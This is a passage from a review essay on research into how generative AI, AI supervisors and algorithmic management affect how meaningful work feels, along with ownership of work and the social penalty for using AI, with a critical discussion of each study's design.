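Zhang and Amos (2026) studied creative work, where doing the task oneself may matter more than it does in planning a meeting or a rota. They interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of working with generative AI. These are *prompting*, in which the worker writes instructions and the system produces the picture or text, and *mending*, in which the worker refines or corrects the system's output. Maya, the copywriter who spends most of the day checking machine-written copy, is mending.

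Zhang and Amos then ran three scenario experiments in the United States, with 157, 166 and 379 participants. According to Nikolova and colleagues, participants in all three judged the work less meaningful when it involved AI than when a person did all of it. Each experiment was fairly small, but finding the same result in three separate samples strengthens the evidence. However, the participants were recruited online, and many had probably never earned a living from creative work.

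Participants expected workers who used AI to have less autonomy and fewer opportunities to use their skills, and these expectations explained the lower meaningfulness ratings. Both ways of working could have this effect. An illustrator who prompts a system chooses the subject and mood but not the individual lines, and has little use for years of drawing practice. An illustrator who corrects the system's pictures still needs a trained eye and hand, but spends the day fixing compositions they didn't choose.

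The finding about skills is consistent with both main theories of meaningful work. The finding about autonomy fits self-determination theory better, because only that theory links autonomy to meaning.

However, Zhang and Amos varied the use of AI and measured autonomy and skill use without varying them. Participants who disliked artists using AI might have rated everything low, which would make the ratings move together even if autonomy had no effect. A stronger test would keep the AI in every version and vary the artist's freedom. For example, one artist could be free to discard the system's picture and start again, while another had to deliver a corrected version of it. If autonomy matters, the first job should seem more meaningful.

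The loss was greatest among participants with a more intrinsic orientation towards work, meaning those who value work for its own sake and not only for what it brings them. Such people would probably miss the process of making something, however good the result. If professional artists tend to share this orientation, results from a sample of the general public may understate how much artists stand to lose.

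The comparison with purely human work also leaves out some possible gains. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* considers support staff and creative workers in other industries as well as specialists, and counts wider access to creative work among the benefits. A café owner who cannot draw might enjoy designing a poster by prompting, and would not otherwise have drawn one by hand. The article also mentions task consolidation. If AI lets one person take a project from idea to finished design instead of passing it between departments, the job has more of what the job characteristics model calls task identity. Zhang and Amos's scenarios involve someone who can already do the whole job, so they are better evidence about trained creative workers than about newcomers.

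### When AI supervises safety

Nikolova's experiment, published in July 2026, is the largest on AI as a superior. In October and November 2025, she asked Dutch adults to judge a factory job before and after the company introduced a new safety system. Of 2,775 people invited from a nationally representative panel, 2,172 completed the survey. Nikolova registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

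All respondents began with the same description of a 40-year-old man who works 40 hours a week on an assembly line, attaching parts, checking for defects or packing products. The work is noisy and often heavy, and deadlines can be tight, but the company follows the safety rules and the atmosphere is friendly. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how satisfied they thought "this worker" was with the job, and how meaningful and socially useful they thought he found it. The average rating for meaningfulness was about 4.6. Respondents also chose a monthly wage they considered fair.

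Each respondent then read about one of three systems:

- *Human supervision:* trained supervisors walk around the factory, look for hazards and signs of fatigue, and advise workers, for example to take a break.
- *AI-only supervision:* an AI system does this with cameras and wearable devices, such as helmets with sensors, and sends the advice itself.
- *Hybrid supervision:* the AI system monitors the factory in the same way, but human supervisors also walk around, review its alerts and give the advice.

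In every version, the company used the data only for safety. Respondents then answered the same questions again, and rated how effective the system was and how well it respected workers' dignity and privacy. The table gives the differences from human supervision in standard deviations. The estimates in the first four rows adjust for each person's earlier answer.

| Judgement | AI-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
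| Work meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Social value of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fair wage | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Respect for dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The differences in fair wage and effectiveness are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The fall in meaningfulness is also small, at roughly an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale, but it was nearly the same when Nikolova excluded people who had misunderstood the scenario or rushed through the survey, and when she controlled for personality. There was little sign that the fall depended on age, education or whether the respondent had a job.

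The estimates for meaningfulness were almost identical under the two AI systems. Nikolova had expected the hybrid system to fall between the other two, because human supervisors would still provide personal contact and take responsibility, while AI would give them better information. Given the margins of error, human involvement could still have recovered up to about 0.08 of the 0.11 loss, but there is no sign in the data that it did.

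This finding fits poorly with the idea that AI supervision lowers meaningfulness mainly by removing human contact, because workers under the hybrid system still meet supervisors on the factory floor and get the advice from them. The much larger falls in perceived dignity and privacy suggest that respondents disliked how the system monitored people. Nikolova reaches a similar conclusion, but added this analysis after the main one, and it does not show that lost dignity or privacy caused the fall in meaningfulness.

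The design also does not show whether the objection was to AI itself. Nikolova describes the three versions as differing only in who does the monitoring, but in the questionnaire both AI versions include cameras and wearable sensors, and the human version includes neither. A worker might object to a helmet that records signs of fatigue whether an algorithm or a supervisor reads the data. In that case, adding a human supervisor would not help much. A fourth group, with human supervisors using the same cameras and sensors, would have separated the effect of AI from that of closer surveillance.

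The fall in social value is also puzzling, because the factory makes the same products under all three systems and Nikolova had expected little effect. People's answers about meaningfulness and social value had a correlation of 0.82 after the change, so respondents may have hardly distinguished between the two. Both ratings could partly reflect a general impression that the job had become worse.

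Economic theory predicts that people would want a worker to earn more if the work became worse, as they might to compensate for noise or danger. Respondents did not want higher pay under the hybrid system, and the more attentive ones gave a fair wage about €27 a month lower. Nikolova suggests that people may see wages as payment for productivity and not for putting up with unpleasant conditions.

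### Algorithmic management and robot bosses

The safety system in Nikolova's scenario can suggest a break, but it does not set the worker's hours, measure output or decide who keeps their job, as a boss might. In *algorithmic management*, software takes over such tasks from managers. Nurski and Hoffmann, in *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, identify four uses of it that can change the quality of a job: telling people how to do their work, scheduling their shifts and tasks, monitoring and disciplining them, and coordinating different tasks.

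A single system can do several of these. Jay, the delivery driver who feels pushed into working at all hours, could get jobs from an app that also picks the route and records how long each delivery takes. Nurski and Hoffmann are concerned with workers' control over their work and with the effects on autonomy, skill use and workload. A driver who must follow the app's route has less say in the work and less use for his knowledge of the city.

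These are effects on the features of a job, and their effect on meaningfulness has to be estimated separately. The European survey by Nikolova and Cnossen allows a rough estimate. If an algorithmic manager reduced someone's autonomy by 20 points out of 100, the relationship they found would imply a fall of about 2.8 points in meaningfulness. This estimate is only an illustration, because the survey did not follow people whose manager became an algorithm. The estimate also leaves out any effect of losing a supportive boss.

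Nikolova cites research that links algorithmic management to standardised tasks, time pressure, an eerie feeling of being watched and fear of job loss. She also suggests that workers may feel safer and more competent when an AI supervisor acts like a mentor and leaves them to interpret its advice and decide what to do. This seems more likely when workers can ignore the advice without penalty. They can turn down a suggestion to rest, for example, but have little choice about an instruction to take the next delivery if refusing means fewer jobs tomorrow.

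Supervisors may also find their work less meaningful. Nikolova cites earlier research in which people who managed others tended to find their work more meaningful, possibly because of the social contact. A safety supervisor who used to talk to workers all day and now reviews alerts on a screen might find the job less worthwhile, even if accidents fall. In her experiment, Nikolova asked only about the man on the assembly line.

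Workers do not always mind handing over control. Human Resources Online's *Would you work for a robot?* describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which workers built things from Lego. A person or a robot could fetch the pieces, but only a person could assemble them. To study how efficiency and satisfaction were related, the researchers varied how much control people had over their own part in the team. Even if workers are content to let a robot organise a short building task, that does not show it would be a good boss over a career. Being satisfied with a smooth task is also different from finding the work meaningful, and a few minutes with Lego give people little reason to care about their professional judgement.

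The direct evidence on meaningfulness under AI superiors is therefore mostly about safety monitoring, a purpose that workers are likely to share. Software that controls people's pay and hours could reasonably be expected to reduce meaningfulness more, but Nikolova's 0.11 is not an estimate of that effect.

### What people can judge from a description

Scenario experiments are good at isolating a cause. A hospital that brings in AI may also change its managers, staffing and targets in the same year, whereas a researcher can change just one sentence in a scenario. Scenarios can also cover arrangements that few employers have tried. And people sometimes have to judge a job from a description alone, much as the Dutch respondents judged the factory. For example, someone who reads in a job advertisement that an AI system will monitor their work must decide whether to apply before experiencing it.

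Nikolova points to earlier research in which answers to scenarios often matched real decisions. But deciding whether to accept a job is different from knowing how it will feel after a year. A scenario could exaggerate the loss of meaningfulness because it draws attention to the one thing that has changed. Respondents who have just read about helmets with sensors will think about the sensors, while a worker who wears one may soon think more about the noise, the deadlines and the people nearby.

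Scenario experiments could also miss losses that build up slowly. Participants can imagine letting AI write a first draft, but it is harder to imagine noticing, two years later, that writing one unaided has become difficult. A short description also cannot convey how much someone would miss a particular colleague. In the meeting experiment, the human colleague was as new to the participants as the AI system was.

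The AI in a scenario also usually works as described. Nikolova told respondents that all three systems performed the same safety functions, which made the comparison fair but left out false alarms, missed hazards and disputes over blame. Participants in the 2022 meeting experiment instead had to guess what an AI colleague could do, and may have pictured something far less capable than the agents of late 2026. A more capable system might be better to work with on a project, or it might leave people with less to contribute, and the old ratings cannot show which.

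Another problem is that the ratings show what other people think AI supervision does to a job. Nikolova asked respondents how meaningful the factory worker would find his job, and about half of them were not in paid work themselves. Their opinions matter for how others see the worker, but he might disagree with them, particularly if the system had once warned him about a faulty machine.

A company that introduced such a system in one factory at a time could provide a more direct answer. Researchers could ask workers about their own jobs beforehand, after a month and after a year, and compare their answers with those from factories still waiting for the system. If privacy complaints faded but meaningfulness stayed lower, surveillance would be a less likely explanation. If both returned to their earlier levels within weeks, the Dutch respondents would have correctly predicted workers' first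 reactions but not the lasting effect on the job.

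## Experiments on ownership, recognition and social image

An AI coworker can change who gets the credit for a piece of work. Someone who only approves a machine's plan may feel little *psychological ownership*, the sense that the work is their own. Their *social image*, meaning how they believe others see them because of their job and how they do it, may also suffer if colleagues conclude that the machine did the hard part. Experiments can measure how much credit people give themselves and one another, while Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap concerns the credit they deserve.

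### Four meetings with TAI

Kuntal Ghosh, Marc Hassenzahl and Shadan Sadeghian studied both kinds of credit in *The New Social Image*, submitted for publication in August 2025. Fifty people watched four short films of an office meeting in which a team lead and three colleagues discuss customer feedback and holiday plans. TAI, a voice assistant in a decorated pot, stands on the table in front of the lead. The researchers scripted and recorded its lines beforehand instead of using a working AI.

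The films differ in how competent TAI is and how much initiative it takes:

- *Competent, speaks on request:* the lead asks for ideas, and TAI recommends a shorter feedback form. Later it explains how shared calendars would show overlapping holidays.
- *Competent, interrupts:* TAI gives much the same advice by finishing the lead's sentences. "I was just about to say the same thing!" the lead replies at one point.
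- *Less competent, speaks on request:* TAI wants to keep a long form that takes customers up to half an hour, and the lead overrules it.
- *Less competent, interrupts:* TAI asks about paper forms that the company gave up months ago, and misunderstands why the lead needs the holiday dates.

Half the viewers answered as if they were the lead, and half as if they were members of the team. Both groups rated the lead's job on the five features of the job characteristics model, from which the researchers calculated the Motivating Potential Score. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so the highest possible score was 125. (The paper prints the formula with a 2 where the original has a 3, but the scores fit the original.)

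| Motivating Potential Score of the lead's job | Lead's viewpoint | Team member's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, speaks on request | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| Competent, interrupts | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| Less competent, speaks on request | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| Less competent, interrupts | 43.9 | 41.1 |

In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that low competence or low proactivity "generally improved" people's feelings about the job. This is true of the averages. From the lead's viewpoint, the two films with a less competent TAI average 45.0 and the two with a competent one average 35.9. But the whole gap comes from the film in which a competent TAI interrupts. When TAI spoke only on request, the lead's job scored slightly higher with the competent version. Team members preferred the less competent version even then, by 48.3 to 40.8, so it may have had some advantage for them.

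Viewers also directly rated how meaningful they found the job, and the ratings followed a similar pattern. Interruptions lowered the ratings only when TAI was competent.

Viewers' comments suggest that a bad assistant did less harm than a good one because its mistakes left the lead something to contribute. When the less competent TAI interrupted, viewers still saw the lead as "the final decision maker", who corrected the machine and taught it something. They saw the lead who worked with the competent one as "TAI's assistant".

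### What the lead lost

The ratings for each feature show what changed when the competent TAI began to interrupt. These are the averages from the lead's viewpoint:

| Feature | Speaks on request | Interrupts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 3.47 | 2.64 | −0.83 |
| Task identity | 3.41 | 2.83 | −0.58 |
| Task significance | 3.45 | 2.90 | −0.55 |
| Autonomy | 3.71 | 2.44 | −1.27 |
| Feedback | 3.81 | 2.57 | −1.24 |

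Autonomy and feedback fell furthest, and they also count for more in the formula. Applying it to these averages gives a score of about 49 for the first film. If only variety, identity and significance had fallen, the score would have dropped to 39. If only autonomy and feedback had fallen, it would have dropped to 22. (These figures differ a little from the published scores, which average each viewer's own result.)

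The fall in autonomy makes sense, since a lead who cannot finish a sentence has little influence on the meeting. Feedback may have fallen because the colleagues were reacting to TAI's ideas instead of the lead's. Team members, however, lowered their rating of the lead's task identity more than their rating of feedback (1.08 points versus 0.70). They may have felt that the lead no longer carried anything through from start to finish.

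The three features that the model links to meaningfulness (variety, identity and significance) fell by only about two thirds of a point on average. The fall in the score therefore overstates the loss of meaning the model would predict, and viewers' direct ratings of meaningfulness are better evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues measured ownership on three scales from 1 to 7. One, territoriality, usually measures how closely people guard their information and resources, but the researchers interpreted it as a sense of control over the work. From the lead's viewpoint, territoriality fell from 5.5 to 2.2 when the competent TAI interrupted, confidence in one's own ability (self-efficacy) fell from 5.8 to 4.2, and accountability fell from 5.7 to 4.5.

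Confidence was lowest, at 3.9, with the less competent TAI that interrupted. Arguing with a machine that is often wrong may preserve a person's authority but leave them doubting how well they are running the meeting. Confidence was highest with the competent TAI that spoke on request, which gave the lead good advice without taking over.

### How the lead looked to the team

Some of the help made the lead's job more pleasant but made the lead look worse. Averaged over both levels of initiative, a competent TAI made viewers in the lead's position feel more positive about the situation and viewers in the team's position feel less positive. One team member remarked that the lead "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself". The less competent TAI had the opposite effect. People in the lead's position called it a waste of time, while team members admired a lead who "knew his job well"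 and kept control of the meeting.

Ratings of the lead's accountability show the same split. When TAI spoke on request, making it more competent raised the rating from 5.4 to 5.7 among people playing the lead, but lowered it from 5.9 to 5.4 among the team. If real teams react like this, a manager could be pleased with an assistant without realising that colleagues give it some of the credit.

Interruptions bothered people in the lead's role more than they bothered team members. Some team members thought the lead had handled TAI "with grace and composure", but people in the lead's role found TAI bossy and intrusive.

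Whether people saw TAI as a teammate or a superior also depended on its behaviour. From the lead's viewpoint, the competent TAI that spoke on request scored 5.4 out of 7 as a teammate and 2.3 as a superior. When it interrupted, it scored 3.0 as a teammate and 5.2 as a superior. The researchers had introduced it in every film as the same system for administrative and project tasks.

The fall from 50.2 to 21.5 is about 1.4 standard deviations, more than ten times the loss of meaningfulness in Nikolova's factory experiment, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. Each person saw all four films, which made the contrasts obvious, and the competent TAI that took the initiative was also rude. We can't tell from these films whether people would also mind an AI agent that takes the initiative without interrupting anyone, such as by preparing an agenda overnight.

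Only 25 people took each viewpoint, and the researchers did not assign the viewpoints at random. They gave the lead's part to people who supervised others and the team's part to people who reported to a supervisor. Differences between the two viewpoints may partly reflect differences in how managers and other employees think about AI. Everyone judged one character in one scripted meeting, and viewers found it harder to imagine themselves in the films with interruptions. The researchers did not measure whether TAI's advice improved the team's results, and better results might also earn a lead some respect.

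Ghosh and colleagues expect an AI's initiative to matter less for the social image of people who work alone, such as remote workers and solo artists, because few colleagues see them using the AI. But these people usually hand their work to someone, who may learn how they made it.

### The social evaluation penalty

Everyone in TAI's meetings could hear what the machine contributed, but more often colleagues see only a finished report and have to guess how much of it the author wrote. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) examined what people conclude in such cases, using four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants.

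In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) draw on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain one another's behaviour. A good report normally suggests that its author is able or hard-working, but readers who know that AI helped have another explanation for its quality. The researchers argue that because AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a result, observers infer that its users are less able and less hard-working.

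*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard, a program that displays data. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

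The second experiment showed that they had reason to worry. The researchers asked 1,215 people to rate employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. Participants judged the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than employees in either of the other groups. Since AI users were rated worse than employees who got help elsewhere, participants were not simply penalizing the need for help. The researchers used 384 descriptions of employees, and the penalty appeared across the ages, genders and occupations described.

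In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the non-user, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

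In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI thought candidates who did were lazier and therefore less suitable, especially for manual work. For the digital task, AI users were not penalised and even seemed slightly more suitable.

Reif told Dolan that the evaluators were giving first impressions of strangers, and that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work. Colleagues usually know one another well, so the effect may be smaller in a real office than in the experiments.

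### Identical work, less credit

Other researchers have since found a similar penalty when people judge finished work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same computer code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues had found no such difference. The two teams used different tasks and evaluators, so it is unclear whether the penalty is generally larger for some groups.

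People also seem to penalize the creator more than the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes experiments in which people judged creative work made with AI about as good as work made by two people. But they thought the creators who had worked with AI had put in less effort and were less competent and less warm, and they trusted these creators less.

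Warmth matters most in work meant to show that someone cares. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found that people were criticised much more for using AI for social tasks than for code or schedules. A manager who has AI write a farewell message to a retiring colleague may therefore lose more respect than one who has it write a budget summary. But the engineers in Acar's study also penalised AI-written code, perhaps because professionals judge the use of AI more harshly in work they take pride in.

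*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also paid workers less for using AI, because they thought those workers deserved less credit. In one experiment, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour to make an advertisement. They offered an average of $47 if the description did not mention AI, and $33 if the designer had asked to use it. In another, a salaried designer's bonus fell from $31 to $16. The penalty appeared in all 11 studies, including two with real payments to gig workers, and it did not depend on the AI user producing worse work.

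One of these studies is relevant to Reif's point about reputation. Participants who imagined a designer they had worked with for four years offered $53 for work done without AI and $40 for work done with it. For a new designer, the amounts were $48 and $36. Familiarity raised the pay but did not reduce the penalty for using AI. However, participants only read a sentence about the four-year relationship, so they lacked the memories they would have of an actual colleague.

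Coworkers may withhold help as well as praise. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people who saw a colleague's use of AI as a sign of laziness were less inclined to help that colleague.

### Giving up accuracy to look independent

The first experiment by Reif and colleagues showed that people expect others to judge them for using AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether that expectation changes how people work. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. The job paid $10, and a personnel specialist's ratings would help decide which 30% of workers could return for a second session at $20.

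Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer to match the AI. All of them knew that the specialist was looking for the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI available, so they had no official reason to avoid the AI's advice.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent slightly longer on their first answers without improving them, and they did not become more selective about which recommendations to accept. They gave up some accuracy, and with it some chance of better-paid work, to look less dependent on the AI.

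Almog also found that workers were afraid of seeming unsure of their own judgement. At the end, workers could choose which quality their public feedback on Upwork would emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI. They worried less about effort and skill, which most studies of the penalty focus on. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record did not make them use the AI more.

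Their fears were realistic. Almog later had returning workers, who had hidden their own reliance on AI, rate one another. They penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy.

Almog measured behaviour rather than meaningfulness, and most experiments on the social penalty measure opinions, hiring or pay. The link to meaningfulness comes from theory. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers count recognition among the five aspects of meaningful work. People who hide their AI use might protect their image but still lose recognition as a source of meaning, because praise for a report may feel hollow when they know how little of it they wrote. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people who had used AI to write poems, arguments and summaries felt less responsible for the results.

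### Will the penalty fade?

In November 2026, *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) described it as "fairly established" that workers view colleagues who use AI negatively. That view might belong to a period when using AI was still unusual. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, frequent AI users judged people who used AI less harshly, and *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast page from the researchers' own school, the Fuqua School of Business, reports that the bias disappeared among frequent users. If more people start using AI frequently, the bias might disappear more widely.

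Research on hiring offers some support for this idea. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI skills improved candidates' chances, particularly with recruiters who often used AI themselves. But an employer may value AI skills on a CV and still see using AI to write a report as a shortcut that deserves less credit.

The best recent test of ordinary office work comes from Atlassian, which sells software for teams. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment from March and April 2026 in which 961 US knowledge workers judged the same email summarising a business proposal. Participants who saw a note saying that the author had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the author for a prominent project. They also rated the author "10x lazier", though a ratio that large can come from low figures, such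 as 2% against 20%.

In a separate Atlassian survey a few weeks later, 94% of knowledge workers said they used AI at work, so the penalty persisted in a group where nearly everyone used AI themselves. Explaining why they had used AI helped authors a little. 51% of participants recommended authors who said they had used it to support the team and client, compared with 43% for those who said it had saved them time. Both groups did worse than authors who did not mention AI.

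Atlassian found a much larger difference between workplaces. Among participants who said their team celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and AI users seemed more efficient than people who did not mention using AI. Molly Sands, head of the research group, said that in technology companies a person who avoids AI is now "the one who has to explain yourself". Colleagues' approval of AI use may matter more than how many of them use it.

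However, the researchers did not randomly assign team culture or evaluators' own AI use. People who already admire AI may use it more, choose employers who celebrate it and judge other users kindly. If so, persuading a sceptical office to use AI would not necessarily make its staff judge AI users more kindly. A company could test this by giving some teams AI tools several months before others, and having both groups judge the same colleagues' work before and after the first teams get the tools. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 penalties is less informative because the experiments used different tasks, questions and participants.

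Employers also cannot rely on younger people to be more accepting of AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants. Patients may want different things from a doctor than employees want from a colleague, but the finding makes it less likely that only older people penalize AI use.

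Once everyone in an office uses AI, knowing that a colleague used it reveals little about their work ethic. But even if the suspicion of laziness fades, people may still credit the machine for what it does and look at which part of the work was the colleague's. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the pay research with 13 studies, found that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay. A copywriter who devises a campaign and has AI produce the variations could benefit from that. Maya corrects copy that a machine has written, so her colleagues might stop thinking her lazy but still not regard the copy as hers.

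## Experiments in which people do real tasks with AI

A copywriter may feel differently about machine-written copy after correcting it for an hour than after reading a description of the job. Several research teams have therefore given people a short task, such as writing an email or choosing a slogan, and asked them about it straight afterwards. The answers mostly concern the meaningfulness of the task, ownership or motivation, rather than the job as a whole.

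### Identical slogans by a person or a machine

In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, run between February and April 2025, 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people from nationally representative panels read that many people drink too little water. They rated how meaningful they found the task of judging slogans for a campaign about this, giving it about 5 out of 7 on average. Everyone then scored the same three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. The only difference was that half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI-powered marketing software had. Afterwards they rated the task's meaningfulness again and said how much they trusted the author to write a good slogan. Finally, they could suggest a slogan of their own.

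The researchers did not predict the direction of the label's effect. Someone who checks a machine's slogans might feel more needed than someone who checks a professional's, because a person has to catch the machine's mistakes. But the checker might also feel that the machine had already done the interesting part.

| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaningfulness (1–7 scale) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
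| Share offering their own slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Trust in the author's creativity (1–5 scale) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Rating of the slogans' creativity (1–5 scale) | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

Meaningfulness fell by 0.07 standard deviations, which is weak evidence for the second possibility. Neither country's estimate is distinguishable from zero on its own, and the combined estimate only just is. When the researchers compared people's final ratings instead of the change in their ratings, the effect shrank to 0.05 standard deviations and the evidence was even weaker.

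Meaningfulness also fell among people who believed that a professional had written the slogans, by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.47 in the Netherlands. People evidently found judging three slogans less worthwhile than they had expected, whoever they thought had written them. In the Netherlands, this drop was nearly seven times as large as the effect of the AI label.

Only about half of the respondents had a job. The label lowered the rating by 0.15 points among those without a job and by about 0.03 among those with one. That difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that workers are indifferent to the label, but the small drop among workers is little direct evidence that they mind it. The label also seemed to matter more to less conscientious Dutch respondents, but many other comparisons between groups found no difference.

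The AI label had a more noticeable effect on effort. About 26% of people offered a slogan, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points means that the label deterred roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have offered one. (*When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own Brookings summary of the experiment, mistakenly calls this a 13% "increase".) Most of the effect came from the Dutch sample, but the difference between the two countries may be due to chance.

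These respondents trusted the software less than the professional and rated its slogans slightly worse, so they are unlikely to have held back because they saw no point in competing with a capable machine. The researchers did not ask about two other possible reasons. Respondents may have felt that the campaign did not really want ideas from people, or they may have thought that an organisation that left its slogans to software did not care much about the cause.

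### When an AI label raised effort

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the story in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers knew that ChatGPT had written it, while the others believed that Brown had.

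The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the end. The required time turned out to be one minute of copying. The 542 people who had offered at least that much read the end and later copied text for a minute. Abel and Johnson report that those who thought AI had written the story typed 19.4% more words, but the averages in their appendix (19.2 words, and 3.3 more for the AI group) give a difference of about 17%.

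When Abel and Johnson capped the most extreme scores, this difference halved to 1.7 words, which could easily be chance. They included the typing count mainly to check whether readers of the "AI" story were dissatisfied and therefore tried less hard, and they found no sign of that.

The two measures also capture different kinds of effort. Readers had already agreed to type for a minute, so only their typing speed could vary, and the text they copied added nothing to the story. People in the slogan experiment could leave without offering anything, and those who stayed had to invent something that would stand beside the work they had just judged. An AI label could discourage people from adding their own ideas to a machine's work without slowing their typing. For an employer, the slogan measure is closer to the kind of effort that a contract cannot require, such as suggesting a better approach.

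Abel and Johnson's main result shows that people's ratings can change without a change in their behavior. The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations but changed neither how much they would pay for the ending nor how long they spent reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because it was more meaningful, yet even in this group the label made no clear difference to how much people offered. By contrast, the slogan judges' ratings of meaningfulness hardly changed, but fewer of them contributed an idea.

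### Copying AI text or drafting first

Nobody used an AI system in either of those experiments. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Lee, Yin and Jia, together with Cheryl Wakslak, had 269 professionals write with one. The participants worked in human resources, communications and management, and the writing tasks resembled their everyday work. The researchers assigned each person to one of three ways of working:

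- *No AI:* the participant wrote the text alone.
- *Passive use:* the participant had AI write the text and copied it.
- *Collaboration:* the participant wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it.

*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, a press release from Yin's university, Penn State, gives the size of the differences. People who copied from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than those who wrote alone. Their ratings of meaningfulness and of their confidence in doing such a task without AI were nearly 10% lower. People who drafted first and then used AI gave about the same ratings as those who wrote alone.

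A 10% fall is much larger than the effect of the slogan label. On a scale like the slogan experiment's, where the average was about 5 out of 7, a 10% fall would be half a point, while the label's effect was less than a tenth of a point. This difference is consistent with people caring more about their own part in the work than about whether a machine was involved, since the slogan judges did the same job under both labels, while the copying group had almost nothing left to do.

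The finding about collaboration is less certain. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations roughly three times in four, so drafting first may have a small negative effect that the study couldn't detect. The researchers also told people in the copying group to use the AI's answer. People who choose to paste in an AI answer because the task bores them might feel no loss, while someone who wanted to write the text could resent being told to copy as much as they resent the AI.

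Other experiments support the finding about ownership. Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, in *Between the Spark and the System* (2026), had 400 people act as journalists and write a short article about either a shortage of teachers or pineapple on pizza. One group wrote a draft of about 100 words and could then have GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, improve it. The other group gave the model a title, some keywords and a length, and edited the draft that came back. Both groups could change every word before submitting, but those who had written the first draft felt more strongly that the article was theirs. People who felt more ownership also tended to have a stronger sense of being a creative person in that role.

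This comparison is closer to ordinary office work than copying is, because most people edit what an AI system gives them. It also fits Zhang and Amos's finding that people see fixing a machine's work as less meaningful than doing all the work themselves.

In the conference poster *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) likewise reported that doing a task with AI reduced perceived meaning and ownership among 408 participants. The reductions were smaller for people who were highly satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because one less meaningful task matters little to someone who finds the rest of their job rewarding.

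### Who makes the creative decisions

Drafting first keeps two things in human hands, the decisions and much of the labour. An experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, partly separates them. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, the students worked in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

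| Arrangement | Idea and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI | AI |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

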